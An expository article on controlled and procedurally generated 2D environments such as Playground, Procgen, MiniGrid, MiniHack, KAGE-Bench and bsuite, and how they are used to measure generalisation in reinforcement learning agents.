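# Procedurally generated 2D environments for studying generalisation in agents

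## What generalisation means for an agent trained in a simulated world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. This program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. In most research the environment is also a program, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot arm. Simulations are cheap and exactly repeatable, and the agent's early mistakes break nothing. However, it can be unclear whether an agent trained for a long time in a simulator has learned something that would be useful elsewhere, or only how to get through the particular situations on which it practised. Generalisation means good behaviour in situations that did not occur in training.

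### One agent, one room

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced Playground, a 2D simulated world. In a much simplified version of one of its tasks, the agent is a hand in a square room, seen from above, with a plant, some water and a sofa. The hand can move, grasp an object and let it go. Its task is to bring the water to the plant, which then grows.

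At each time step, the agent receives an observation, here a list of numbers giving the position of the hand and the type, position, colour and size of every object. It then chooses an action, which is a small movement with the gripper open or closed. The simulator computes the result and returns a new observation and a reward, which in this room is 1 at the step when the water reaches the plant and 0 at every other step. An episode is one complete attempt, from when the simulator sets out the room until the plant grows or time runs out, say after 50 steps.

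The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers often discount rewards that come late, multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), so the agent does slightly better by reaching the reward sooner. The examples below leave out discounting, so a success has a return of 1, a failure has a return of 0, and the average return is the share of episodes in which the plant grows.

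The agent chooses its actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network. It begins with random weights, and the learning algorithm adjusts them to make actions that led to a higher return more probable. The room is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the observation leaves out part of the state (for example, if the hand can sense only nearby objects), the process is partially observable, and a good policy may have to use what the agent saw earlier in the episode.

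### Four things the agent may need

Suppose time runs out and the plant has not grown. The return is 0, and the fault could lie in at least four places.

An agent trained to water a plant in a simulated room can fail for several reasons. It may have trouble with perception. If the observation were a camera image instead of a list, the network would first have to work out which pixels are water and which are sofa. The agent may also misunderstand the instruction. If the researcher tells it in words which of several tasks to carry out, it has to connect "grow the plant" with a particular object and outcome. It may also explore too little. The reward is 0 until the water first touches the plant, so an agent that never happens to carry water there has nothing to learn from, however well it perceives the room. Finally, the agent may fail to generalise, watering this plant reliably but failing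 when the plant stands in another corner.

The four are hard to distinguish from an agent's behaviour alone. A network that recognises only green plants will not water a yellow one, which looks like a failure to generalise but is arguably a failure of perception. An agent that explores little has fewer situations to generalise from. Colas and colleagues therefore used lists of features as observations and a small artificial grammar as the language, to study how agents invent goals without the added difficulties of perception and full language.

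### Why a score on the training levels is not enough

In a room that never changes, an agent can succeed every time by following a fixed script, such as moving six steps right, closing the gripper, moving eight steps up and opening it. Such a policy is open-loop, meaning that it ignores what the agent observes. A closed-loop policy finds the water, takes it to wherever the plant is and corrects errors on the way. Both policies earn a return of 1 in every episode, so the score in that room cannot distinguish them, however many episodes a researcher runs.

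For years the common test bed for agents was the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that lets an agent play Atari 2600 games. Almost all the games were deterministic and started the same way each time, so repeating the same actions gave the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores the sequences of play it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally trying a random action to find a better sequence. In a 2015 evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

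Machado and colleagues then made the games a little unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would ignore the new action and repeat the previous one. In the game Asterix, the Brute, a memoriser, had originally scored about twice as high as DQN, a neural network learner that responds to what is on the screen. With the change, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

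Varying the starting state slightly may not be enough to test generalisation. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) examines agents that learn by copying an expert. Two of the standard tests for these agents are CartPole (balance a pole on a moving cart) and MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill). Each episode begins from a different state, but the starting states are so similar that replaying one recorded sequence of the expert's actions from a new one gives results comparable to the expert's.

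Training on many levels does not help an agent generalise if the levels always come in the same order. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents this way in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The agents were competent on the first several levels but almost helpless when levels came at random.

### Levels as contexts

The researcher therefore needs a collection of rooms, some for training and others for testing. Researchers usually formalise this as a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a variable c, the context, that determines everything the simulator sets before an episode begins. In some environments c is a random seed, and in others it is a list of parameters, such as the coordinates of the plant and the water, the friction of the floor, and the task.

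Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the full state as a pair (s, c), where s is the ordinary state of the room. They impose one condition on the transition function:

T((s′, c′) | (s, c), a) = 0 whenever c′ ≠ c

The context c stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes. The starting state comes from a distribution p(s | c), and the reward, transitions and observations may also depend on c. Only the set of available actions is the same for every context. Fixing c gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which is a single level.

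Murphy defines the context as hidden from the agent, while Kirk and colleagues allow it to be hidden or visible. For example, the position of the plant appears in the observation, but the agent can discover the friction of the floor only by moving and seeing how far the hand slides.

Let C be the set of all contexts. The researcher picks a subset C_train for training and a subset C_test for testing, and the agent may take a fixed number of steps in the training levels. The researcher then measures R(π, C_test), the finished policy's return averaged over the test levels. The test is zero-shot if the agent has had no training on those levels and no data from them. A policy with a memory may still adjust to a level's friction during the first few steps of a test episode, but it cannot carry anything over to the next episode. Some researchers allow more adaptation. For example, *Unsupervised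 Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reports few-shot scores on a set of small grid worlds, measured after 20 episodes of adaptation to each new task.

### The generalisation gap

The difference between the two averages is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels)

Suppose an agent trains on 200 rooms and waters the plant in 190 of them, for an average return of 0.95. In 200 new rooms it succeeds 120 times, for an average of 0.60, so its generalisation gap is 0.35. The open-loop script from the single room would score 1.00 in that room and perhaps 0.03 in the new rooms, a gap of 0.97.

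These are averages over a sample of levels, and the sample has to be large. With 200 test rooms, the figure of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.035. With 20, it would be about 0.11, too large to distinguish most competing methods. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes current practice as brute-force testing, in which researchers run agents in many unseen environments and count successes. It objects to the resources this takes.

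A small gap can mean that an agent performs equally badly in the training and test rooms. Suppose an agent picks its actions at random and waters the plant in 4% of rooms. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the training rooms, so if the same generator made both sets, its expected return is 0.04 in each and the gap is zero. By this measure, an agent that has learned nothing generalises perfectly. Kirk and colleagues make the same point, and add that the gap is also misleading when the test levels are easier or harder than the training levels.

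Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of Heist, a game from the Procgen suite that gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. Keshari then tested them on 100 new levels and ran a random agent on both sets.

| Agent playing Heist | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
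| Trained for 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Acting at random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The random agent's gap of 0.39 is about what chance would produce, since its held-out score alone has a standard error of 0.24. On the held-out levels, neither group of trained agents did detectably better than random play. The longer run raised the score on the training levels but left the held-out score where it was. That run also used more parallel copies of the game, so length was not the only difference. Ranking the three by smallest gap would put the random agent first and the agents from the longer run last.

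Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents by their return on the test levels, with the gap between training and test return as a supplement. The gap can help someone choose between two methods with equal test return, or check that an agent's performance after training will not fall far below its performance during training, if that is their main concern.

### New states, new levels, new goals, new dynamics

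A situation can be new in several ways, and success with one kind of novelty says little about the others.

The mildest case is a new state within a familiar level. The plant and the water are in their usual places, but someone moves the hand to a part of the room it never normally visits. For most of the history of reinforcement learning, "generalisation" meant handling this case. Even this can be difficult, because an agent that always takes the same route can come to rely on its own habits. It might treat having just moved right six times as a sign that it has reached the water, which fails when it is off that route. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding, and cites evidence that well-trained agents in simulated robotics tasks do badly when they start from states their own policies would not have reached.

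A new level changes c, typically by starting the objects in different places. Testing an agent on new levels is reasonable as long as the skill that solved the old levels also solves the new ones, a condition that *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets for its own experiments. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents in simple simulated control tasks generalised well once their training data were diverse enough.

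With a new goal, the room may be entirely familiar but the reward function is different, because the agent must now grow a cactus, for example, or take the water to the sofa. The policy then also needs the goal g as an input, π(a | s, g), since the room doesn't show what the researcher wants. Colas and colleagues measure success separately on known goals, which a scripted partner describes to the agent during training, and on goals the partner never describes. Every undescribed goal is a new combination of familiar words, but the agent may have practised some of them, because it also invents its own goals by recombining words. They call the test with known goals a test on "new states", but the simulator lays out a new scene for every episode, so in the vocabulary used here it is a test on new levels.

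New dynamics change the transition function, so the same actions lead to different states, for example when the floor is more slippery or the water is heavier. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in one fixed environment kept improving there, but their scores stayed low in versions with altered physical parameters.

Some authors add a fifth kind, in which only appearance changes. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside layout, dynamics and goals. Changes in appearance matter a great deal for an agent that works from images and much less for one that receives a list of object features.

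Researchers have not studied these kinds of variation equally. Among the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, the starting state varies in 42, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19, in part because rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. They also doubt that any method could improve every kind of generalisation, because a change that helps with one kind of novelty may hurt with another. A claim that an agent generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of novelty.

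Researchers who study generalisation and exploration in a small 2D world can vary the layout, the goal or the physics separately, and can give the agent objects that are already identified. But such a world leaves out much of what an agent would face elsewhere.

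## What makes an environment controlled, with Playground as the example

An environment is controlled if a researcher can set its factors of variation one at a time. The room with the plant and the water was a simplified scene from Playground, which has more objects, more rules and a small language. The researcher decides some of what happens in Playground and leaves the rest to chance.

### The world of Playground

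Playground is a flat square, 2.4 units on each side. It has no grid, so the hand and the objects can be anywhere. The hand is a disc 0.05 units across and starts every episode at the centre. Colas and colleagues put three objects in each scene, each 0.2 to 0.3 units in size, at random positions where none touch.

At each step the agent outputs three numbers between −1 and 1. Two of them move the hand, by at most 0.15 units in any direction, so crossing the square takes at least 16 steps. The gripper closes when the other number is positive. If the hand is empty and the gripper closes while touching an object, the hand picks the object up.

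There are 32 types of object:

| Category | Object types | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | dog, cat, chameleon, human, fly, parrot, mouse, lion, pig, cow | food or water |
| Plants | cactus, carnivorous plant, flower, tree, bush, grass, algae, tea, rose, bonsai | water only |
| Furniture | door, chair, desk, lamp, table, cupboard, sink, window, sofa, carpet | nothing |
| Supplies | water, food | nothing |

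A fifth category, "living thing", covers animals and plants. Every object is also red, blue or green, and the simulator picks the exact shade at random.

The agent receives the whole scene as a state vector. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper, describes the format. For each object, 32 numbers give the type, with a 1 for the matching type (a cactus, say) and 0 for all the others. Two more give the position, three the colour, one the size, and one whether the hand is holding the object. That makes 39 numbers per object, or 117 for three objects, and the hand's position and the state of the gripper bring the total to 120. The agent also receives the change in each number since the episode began, for 240 in all. It needs the changes because it can't tell from a plant's current size alone whether the plant has grown.

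These numbers make a cactus exactly as different from a rose as from a sofa, so they don't mark it as a plant. The agent has to work out the categories from language and from what happens when it brings food or water to objects. Colas and colleagues believed that Playground was the first environment to have object categories and rules that depend on them.

### The grammar and the social partner

The goals are short sentences built on three verbs. "Go" takes one of nine zones, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" takes a colour or "any", followed by an object type or category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any furniture". It can also take a colour alone, as in "grasp any blue thing". "Grow" works the same way but applies only to living things. Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals, but multiplying out their word lists gives 255, with 9 for "go", 151 for "grasp" and 95 for "grow". An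 agent that recombines words can also produce grammatical but impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp".

Playground includes a "social partner", a fixed function in the program that stands in for a human caregiver. One of its two jobs is to arrange the scene at the start of each episode to suit the goal the agent has picked. If the goal is "grow red cat", the partner adds a red cat, some food or water, and a random object. For a "go" goal, all three objects are random. The agent therefore always has what it needs, usually along with something irrelevant.

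At the end of the episode, the partner returns sentences that are true of the final state. If the hand finishes holding a red door, these include "you grasp red door", "you grasp any door" and "you grasp any red thing". The agent drops the word "you" and can use each sentence as a goal later. The researchers reserve some sentences for testing generalisation, and the partner never returns these.

The environment gives no reward, so the agent trains a second network to predict whether a sentence is true of a given state. The partner's sentences serve as positive examples. For negative examples, the agent uses all the goals it already knows that the partner did not mention. These negative examples are reliable only if the partner mentions everything that is true, as it does by default.

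Because the partner is a function, the researchers could weaken it and measure the effect. When the partner was present in only 10% of episodes, agents that invented their own goals did about as well on the held-out goals as agents that always had the partner but did not invent goals. Agents that invented goals also reached this level when the partner gave only one true and one false description per episode.

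### What the designers removed and what they kept

Colas and colleagues argue that "the study of new mechanisms requires the use of controlled environments". They left images and free language out of Playground, and they gave the agent no outside reward, so it has to judge its own success. They avoided pretrained language models because they wanted the agent to start with no knowledge of language or of what it could do with the objects.

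Playground keeps continuous movement, so even a simple goal requires the agent to learn to steer and grip. It also keeps rules that combine, because an agent that invents goals by recombining words needs a world where new combinations mean something. The rule for plants is useful because it breaks a natural pattern. An agent that has only grown animals has good reason to try food on a cactus, and it will fail.

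Removing perception from the agent's task moves work to the people who build the environment. Karch and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must currently supply the object features.

Their paper also gives an example of control in use. They trained agents in scenes with three objects and tested them with more, changing nothing else. Performance on the training goals remained reasonable with up to 10 objects, but performance on held-out goals dropped quickly as objects were added. The policy network computes one set of numbers for each object and adds the sets together, so the total it acts on shifts as the number of objects grows. They suggested this shift as the cause of the drop. If the test scenes had also had new colours or larger rooms, those changes could have explained it too.

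### Five properties of a "toy world"

People often call an environment like Playground a toy world, a term that conflates at least five properties. A world is two-dimensional if its objects lie on a plane. It is small if a person could list all its kinds of object and all its rules. It is symbolic if the agent receives codes or numbers that identify the objects, rather than an image. It is procedurally generated if an algorithm makes its levels, and controllable if the researcher can set what differs between those levels.

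Playground has all five properties, so it is easy to attribute the benefits of one to another. Other well-known environments have only some of them.

| Environment | Two-dimensional | Small | Symbolic | Procedurally generated | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Atari games | yes | some games | no | no | a few game modes |
| Procgen | yes | fairly | no | yes | seed and two difficulty settings |
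| MiniGrid | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| MiniHack | yes | as the researcher chooses | yes, with images optional | yes | yes |
| NetHack | yes | no | yes | yes | seed only |
| XLand | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Atari games are two-dimensional, but the agent usually receives the screen as an image, and the standard versions have few adjustable settings. This is a limit of the software rather than the games. Kirk and colleagues mention a project that rewrote three Atari games with many adjustable parameters, which made it possible to study how agents trained on one version behaved in others.

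Procgen is also two-dimensional, but perception is a large part of the task. In each of its 16 games, the agent receives a 64×64 pixel colour image. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* explains that success depends mainly on recognising the important things in the image and responding with the right movements.

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, is closer to Playground. Each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or box, in one of six colours. A key opens a door of the same colour. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) describes the agent as receiving a partial view of the grid and a written mission. The field that holds the view is called "image", but by default it contains codes for the type, colour and state of each nearby tile.

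MiniGrid tasks have simple goals. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. In FourRooms, it must find the green square in a maze of four connected rooms, with both placed at random. The agent receives a reward only if it succeeds before time runs out. Researchers still use these tasks. The 2025 paper *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* includes six MiniGrid tasks.

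MiniGrid's controllability is harder to judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) lists the grid size and the numbers of rooms and objects as easy to change. *BabyAI* (2018), which builds a set of language tasks on MiniGrid, also notes that room size is often adjustable. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless class MiniGrid as purely seed-based, perhaps because these settings control how large and crowded a level may be, while the seed determines where everything goes.

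NetHack is a dungeon game from the era of text terminals. Its levels are grids of characters, so an agent can receive them in symbolic form, but the game is very complex. Players descend through more than 50 generated levels full of monsters and items, and people often take years to win for the first time. XLand is a three-dimensional world and the most complex of these environments to simulate, yet its creators can configure its goals and rules as well as its terrain.

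### MiniHack and its level descriptions

In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) set out to fill a gap between whole games and small controlled worlds. Whole games such as NetHack are too complicated for researchers to isolate a single question. Small worlds such as MiniGrid suit a first test of an idea, but making them gradually richer takes a lot of engineering. MiniHack lets researchers build their own levels from NetHack's parts, which include more than 580 types of monster and 450 items.

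MiniHack lets researchers use the level-description language that NetHack's developers had already written. A description can fix some parts of a level and leave others open, for example by specifying any monster at any position. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the language also has variables, loops and conditional statements.

One short example program generates a 10-by-10 area with two rivers. It picks lava, water or ice at random for both rivers, then places two random monsters, turns 5% of the floor into trees and puts a staircase somewhere. To test whether lava is what makes an agent fail, a researcher can replace the random choice with lava in one set of levels and water in another. The monsters, the trees and the course of the rivers still vary from level to level, so the agent cannot memorise the levels.

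The researcher can also choose what the agent observes, which actions it can take and which events earn a reward. The agent may receive object codes, an image, or text descriptions of its surroundings. Most navigation tasks need little more than movement, while the tasks about using items offer 75 actions.

Samvelyan and colleagues also rebuilt several MiniGrid tasks. In 2021 existing methods could already solve every task in MiniGrid, so the team wanted a way to make the tasks gradually harder. Their extreme version of MultiRoom, in which the agent crosses a chain of rooms, adds monsters and locked doors and replaces the walls with lava.

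MiniHack's copies of MiniGrid tasks are not exact. Keys in NetHack have no colour, so the copy of one task no longer requires the agent to match keys to doors. Doors in MiniHack sometimes fail to open, and the agent moves in compass directions instead of turning and stepping forward. Samvelyan and colleagues maintain that the copies test the same abilities, but an agent's scores on the original and the copy could differ for reasons unrelated to the difficulty a researcher has added.

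### Black-box and controllable generation

Procgen and MiniHack both generate levels by algorithm, but they give the researcher very different amounts of control. Kirk and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generation. In black-box generation, the researcher supplies only a random seed and the program makes every other choice. In controllable generation, the researcher sets the factors directly. These factors can be continuous values (such as friction), whole numbers (such as the number of monsters) or unordered options (such as colour schemes). Earlier writers used "procedural content generation" for both kinds, but Kirk and colleagues reserve it for the black-box kind, which appears in 21 of the 55 environments they catalogued, often alongside controllable factors.

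Suppose Playground's generator took only a seed. Seed 17 might produce a green cactus, a red sofa and some water, and seed 18 a blue dog, a lamp and a pig. Seeds are only labels, so neighbouring seeds would produce scenes no more similar than distant seeds would. A researcher who suspects that the sofa gets in the agent's way needs pairs of scenes that differ only in the sofa, and trying more seeds would be a very slow way to find them.

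Kirk and colleagues argue that in a purely seed-based environment, the only meaningful choice in designing a test is whether to train on one level, a limited set, or all of them. They add that the researcher cannot measure generalisation along a particular factor without labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart, and that taking it apart to set a factor is often more work than recording the factor's value. It is also hard, they argue, to confirm that a test level contains a new combination of features, because nobody has a list of the combinations that occurred in training.

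Direct control lets a researcher run many tests that they couldn't specify by choosing a seed. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains in some levels with reduced friction and normal gravity, and in others with reduced gravity and normal friction. The researcher can then test it with both reduced at once, or with values lower than any in training.

A researcher who can place objects directly gets the right scene every time. Recording what the generator does and sorting the levels afterwards works for common features but badly for rare ones, which are often the ones a researcher needs. To see whether an agent chooses water over food for a cactus, for example, the scene must contain all three. If a generator drew three types independently from Playground's 32, this would happen about once in 5,500 scenes.

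### The case for maximal diversity

Procgen deliberately gives up this kind of control. Its generating programs have "maximal freedom" within basic design constraints, and they vary each game's layout, its artwork, and when and where things appear. An agent must cope with all of this variation at once to do well. The Procgen paper argues that learning to do so is both harder and more relevant than mastering a few fixed levels.

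Another argument for this approach is that an algorithm with few restrictions will produce combinations that nobody planned. People who set each factor by hand can vary only the factors they have thought of, so their levels may leave out the variation that matters most. However, the algorithm can combine only features that its programmers included, so no generator is free of their assumptions.

Procgen's designers also controlled a good deal in advance. They chose games that require almost no memory and that standard agents can learn without special rewards for exploration. They believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable, and every game uses the same image format and the same 15 actions. These decisions remove some possible causes of failure, as Playground's do. But apart from a few optional variants, they are the same in every experiment, so a researcher can seldom use them to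 find out which remaining factor caused a failure.

Kirk and colleagues accept part of the case for diversity. They agree that generation is often the only good way to get a wide variety of layouts, and that purely seed-based environments are useful for checking that an improvement in a learning algorithm is robust. Such environments may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms copes better with varied levels, but they make it harder to find out why one does badly.

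For new environments, they recommend that an algorithm fill in the low-level detail while the researcher controls the important factors. Their examples include MiniHack and Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated floor layouts in which the researcher can choose the visual style. They would also like researchers to report scores on several test sets, each for a different kind of generalisation, instead of a single average. In 2021 very few environments had the settings this requires.

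Playground is designed in much the same way. The researchers choose the words, the rules, the goals to hold out and the partner's behaviour, while the program randomises positions, sizes and shades. The agent's choice of goal also determines some of the objects in the scene. The researchers therefore control how scenes are generated, but not how often each kind of scene occurs during training.

### Varying one visual factor at a time

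An environment can be controlled and still give the agent images, which Playground leaves out. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) controls what the images show in a simple 2D platform game where the agent runs to the right and jumps over gaps. The agent receives only a 128 × 128 pixel image. A single configuration file holds 93 parameters for features such as the background, the lighting and the character's appearance.

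The benchmark has 34 pairs of configurations. The agent trains in one configuration of each pair and is tested in the other, which differs in one aspect of the picture but has the same physics and rewards.

Cherepanov and colleagues also prove why this allows them to attribute a failure to the picture. Let ξ stand for the visual settings, and let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game shows image o when its true state is s. An agent that chooses actions from images, with policy π(a | o), then behaves in each true state as follows:

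π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

The formula averages the agent's choices over all the images it might receive in that state. The return from playing the game with settings ξ equals the return π_ξ would earn if it could observe the true state. Changing the picture changes only π_ξ, so any drop in the score must come from the agent's response to the picture. The proof assumes an agent without memory, and the tested agent chose each action from a single frame.

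This agent was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 25 million steps per run, with ten runs per pair. Success means covering nearly the full length of the course.

| What changes in the picture | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
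| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

The scores are the best each run reached at any point in training, averaged over runs and pairs, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, some changes that would barely trouble a person nearly eliminated success. Removing all colour from the image, for example, cut the success rate by 98%.

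The average return would have hidden some of this. With filters, the distance the agent covered fell by only 11.7%, but it rarely finished the course. Success rates also need careful interpretation, because a policy that only runs right and jumps, without using the image, succeeds 59% of the time, although its return is far worse than that of the trained agents. The agents tested with filters or new lighting finished much less often than this policy, so they were reacting to the altered image in ways that made them perform worse.

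The averages also hide large differences between pairs. An agent trained on a black background lost 92% of its success rate when tested on a purple one. An agent trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% when tested on three other colours, and one trained with three photographs as backgrounds lost nothing when tested with another photograph. More variety in training helped, and because the design is controlled, researchers can tell which kind of variety was responsible.

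The order of the table is less certain than the size of the drops. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, and they warn that the order may differ for other agents. The result for the layout comes from one pair, a change from cyan to red. They also tried covering random patches of the image with coloured blocks during training, which improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs but left large gaps.

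The design deliberately leaves out interactions between changes. An agent might cope with a new background and with dimmer light separately but fail when both change together, and comparing pairs that differ in only one respect would not reveal this. A researcher could test such a combination by editing the configuration file, but that test alone would not show which change caused a failure.

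## The argument for removing perception and free language

The case for building a world like Playground rests on an argument about what an experiment can establish. Designers usually give it in a sentence or two. In full, it has five premises:

1. An agent's score in a rich world is the joint product of several abilities, such as perception, language, exploration and control.
2. A researcher therefore cannot assign a change in that score to any one of them.
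3. Supplying a list of objects and a fixed grammar holds two of the abilities, perception and language, constant.
4. Runs in such a world are cheap, so researchers can afford repeated trials and control conditions.
5. The mechanism under study works in the same way once the rest is gone.

If all five premises are true, a researcher can learn how a mechanism works in a small world and expect the lesson to apply in larger ones. Premises 1 to 4 concern the experiment itself, but premise 5 concerns every other world, so only experiments in richer worlds can test it.

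### What a change in a score establishes

If the agent in the room with the plant works from camera images, it succeeds only when it identifies the objects correctly and then chooses the right movements. If these two steps are independent, its success rate is the product of their separate success rates. When both are 50%, the plant grows in 25% of episodes.

If a researcher adds a new exploration method and success rises to 30%, the method could have produced that score by improving either the agent's choice of action or its perception from 0.5 to 0.6. Perception may improve because an agent that handles more objects has more varied images to learn from.

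Premise 2 needs a qualification. If two groups of agents differ only in the exploration method, and there are enough runs, the researcher does know that the method caused the improvement, but cannot tell from the score which ability improved. That matters to anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere, because a method that works by improving perception is of little use to an agent that already receives a list of objects.

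### How many runs it takes to see an improvement

Weak perception also makes improvements in other abilities harder to detect. Suppose the new method raises the probability of choosing the right action from 0.5 to 0.6. With perfect perception, success rises from 50% to 60%, but if the agent perceives correctly only half the time, success rises from 25% to 30%, which is half the gain.

Agents trained by the same method from different random seeds end up with different scores, so a small gain is easy to lose in the variation between runs. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each of two conditions is:

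n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With σ at 10 points, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 16 runs per condition, or 32 in total. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 63 per condition, or 126 in total.

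A σ of 10 points is realistic. In the main Playground experiments, Colas and colleagues found about that much variation between seeds in the success rate on held-out goals.

The fourfold difference depends on σ staying the same when perception gets worse. If all the variation between runs came from the choice of action, halving every score would also halve σ, and 16 runs would be enough in both cases. But when an agent must learn to recognise objects from images, scores also vary because some seeds learn this better than others. The number of runs needed could therefore be above or below 63, and a researcher would have to measure σ in both settings to find out.

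### One ability per environment: bsuite

An unchanged score can be hard for a researcher to interpret. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes someone who believes that better exploration is the key to a hard problem, builds an agent to explore better, and finds that it scores no higher. The agent may not explore any better, or it may explore better while something else holds the score down. The experiment may have taken days and cost thousands of dollars without showing which explanation is right.

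bsuite is a collection of small environments that each target one ability, or a few at most. "Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning" compares them to the unit tests that programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. Each experiment should be targeted, simple, challenging, fast and scalable. Scalable means that the researcher can raise the difficulty smoothly and see where an agent begins to fail.

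One experiment tests memory. The agent receives a signal, −1 or +1, at the first step and must repeat it at the last step. Nothing in between matters, so the difficulty depends only on the length of the episode, which ranges from 1 to 100 steps.

Another, called deep sea, tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right as it falls. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving left carries none. An agent that moves right at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end, but until it has found that reward, the penalties teach it to move left. An agent that acts at random finds the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, which is about 1 in 1,000 when N is 10 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ when N is 50. Each agent has 10,000 episodes.

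Osband and colleagues ran three agents on the memory and deep sea tasks. A2C, which had a recurrent network that could carry information between steps, did well on memory up to 30 steps and then fell to chance. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, a variant with no memory but designed to explore, learned nothing once the signal was more than one step back. In deep sea, only Bootstrapped DQN did well, and its learning time grew steadily with grid size, up to the largest size, 50.

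In a game that needs both memory and exploration, A2C and Bootstrapped DQN might both score badly, but for opposite reasons. Testing the two skills separately reveals this, and can also identify the cause of a failure quite precisely. For example, A2C's memory failed at 30 steps, exactly the number of steps through which the researchers had passed error signals back during training.

This design does not show how abilities work together. Osband and colleagues present bsuite as a complement to larger challenges and acknowledge that it covers only some of the important issues. Playground is less simplified. Its agents have to steer, learn words and explore all at once, so a failure still has several possible causes, though fewer than in a game played from images.

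### Keeping the task and changing its presentation

A researcher who suspects that perception is limiting an agent's performance can test this without building a new environment, by giving the agent the same task once as images and once as symbols. A large difference between the scores would suggest that perception is a cause.

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) did this at DeepMind with *Alchemy*, a 3D game in which the agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron for points. The potions' effects change from episode to episode, with 167,424 possible sets of rules, or "chemistries". Some regularities never change, such as potions coming in pairs with opposite effects. Each episode has ten rounds under one chemistry, so a good player experiments early and uses what it learns in the later rounds.

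The symbolic version has the same chemistries, but the agent receives a list of the features of every stone and potion. It acts by naming a stone and a container, so it does not need to walk or grasp.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Trained agent, 3D version | 156.2 |
| Trained agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Simple rule that uses potions at random | 145.7 |
| Ideal player that tracks every chemistry still possible | 284.4 |

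Removing perception and movement made no difference to the trained agent, which barely beat the random rule in either version, so its main problem was working out the chemistry. The symbolic agent also had far more practice because its episodes were shorter. Over 20 billion steps, it got about a billion attempts, while the 3D agent got 4.4 million.

If the symbolic agent had done better, it would have been unclear whether perception or movement was the obstacle, because the symbolic version removes both.

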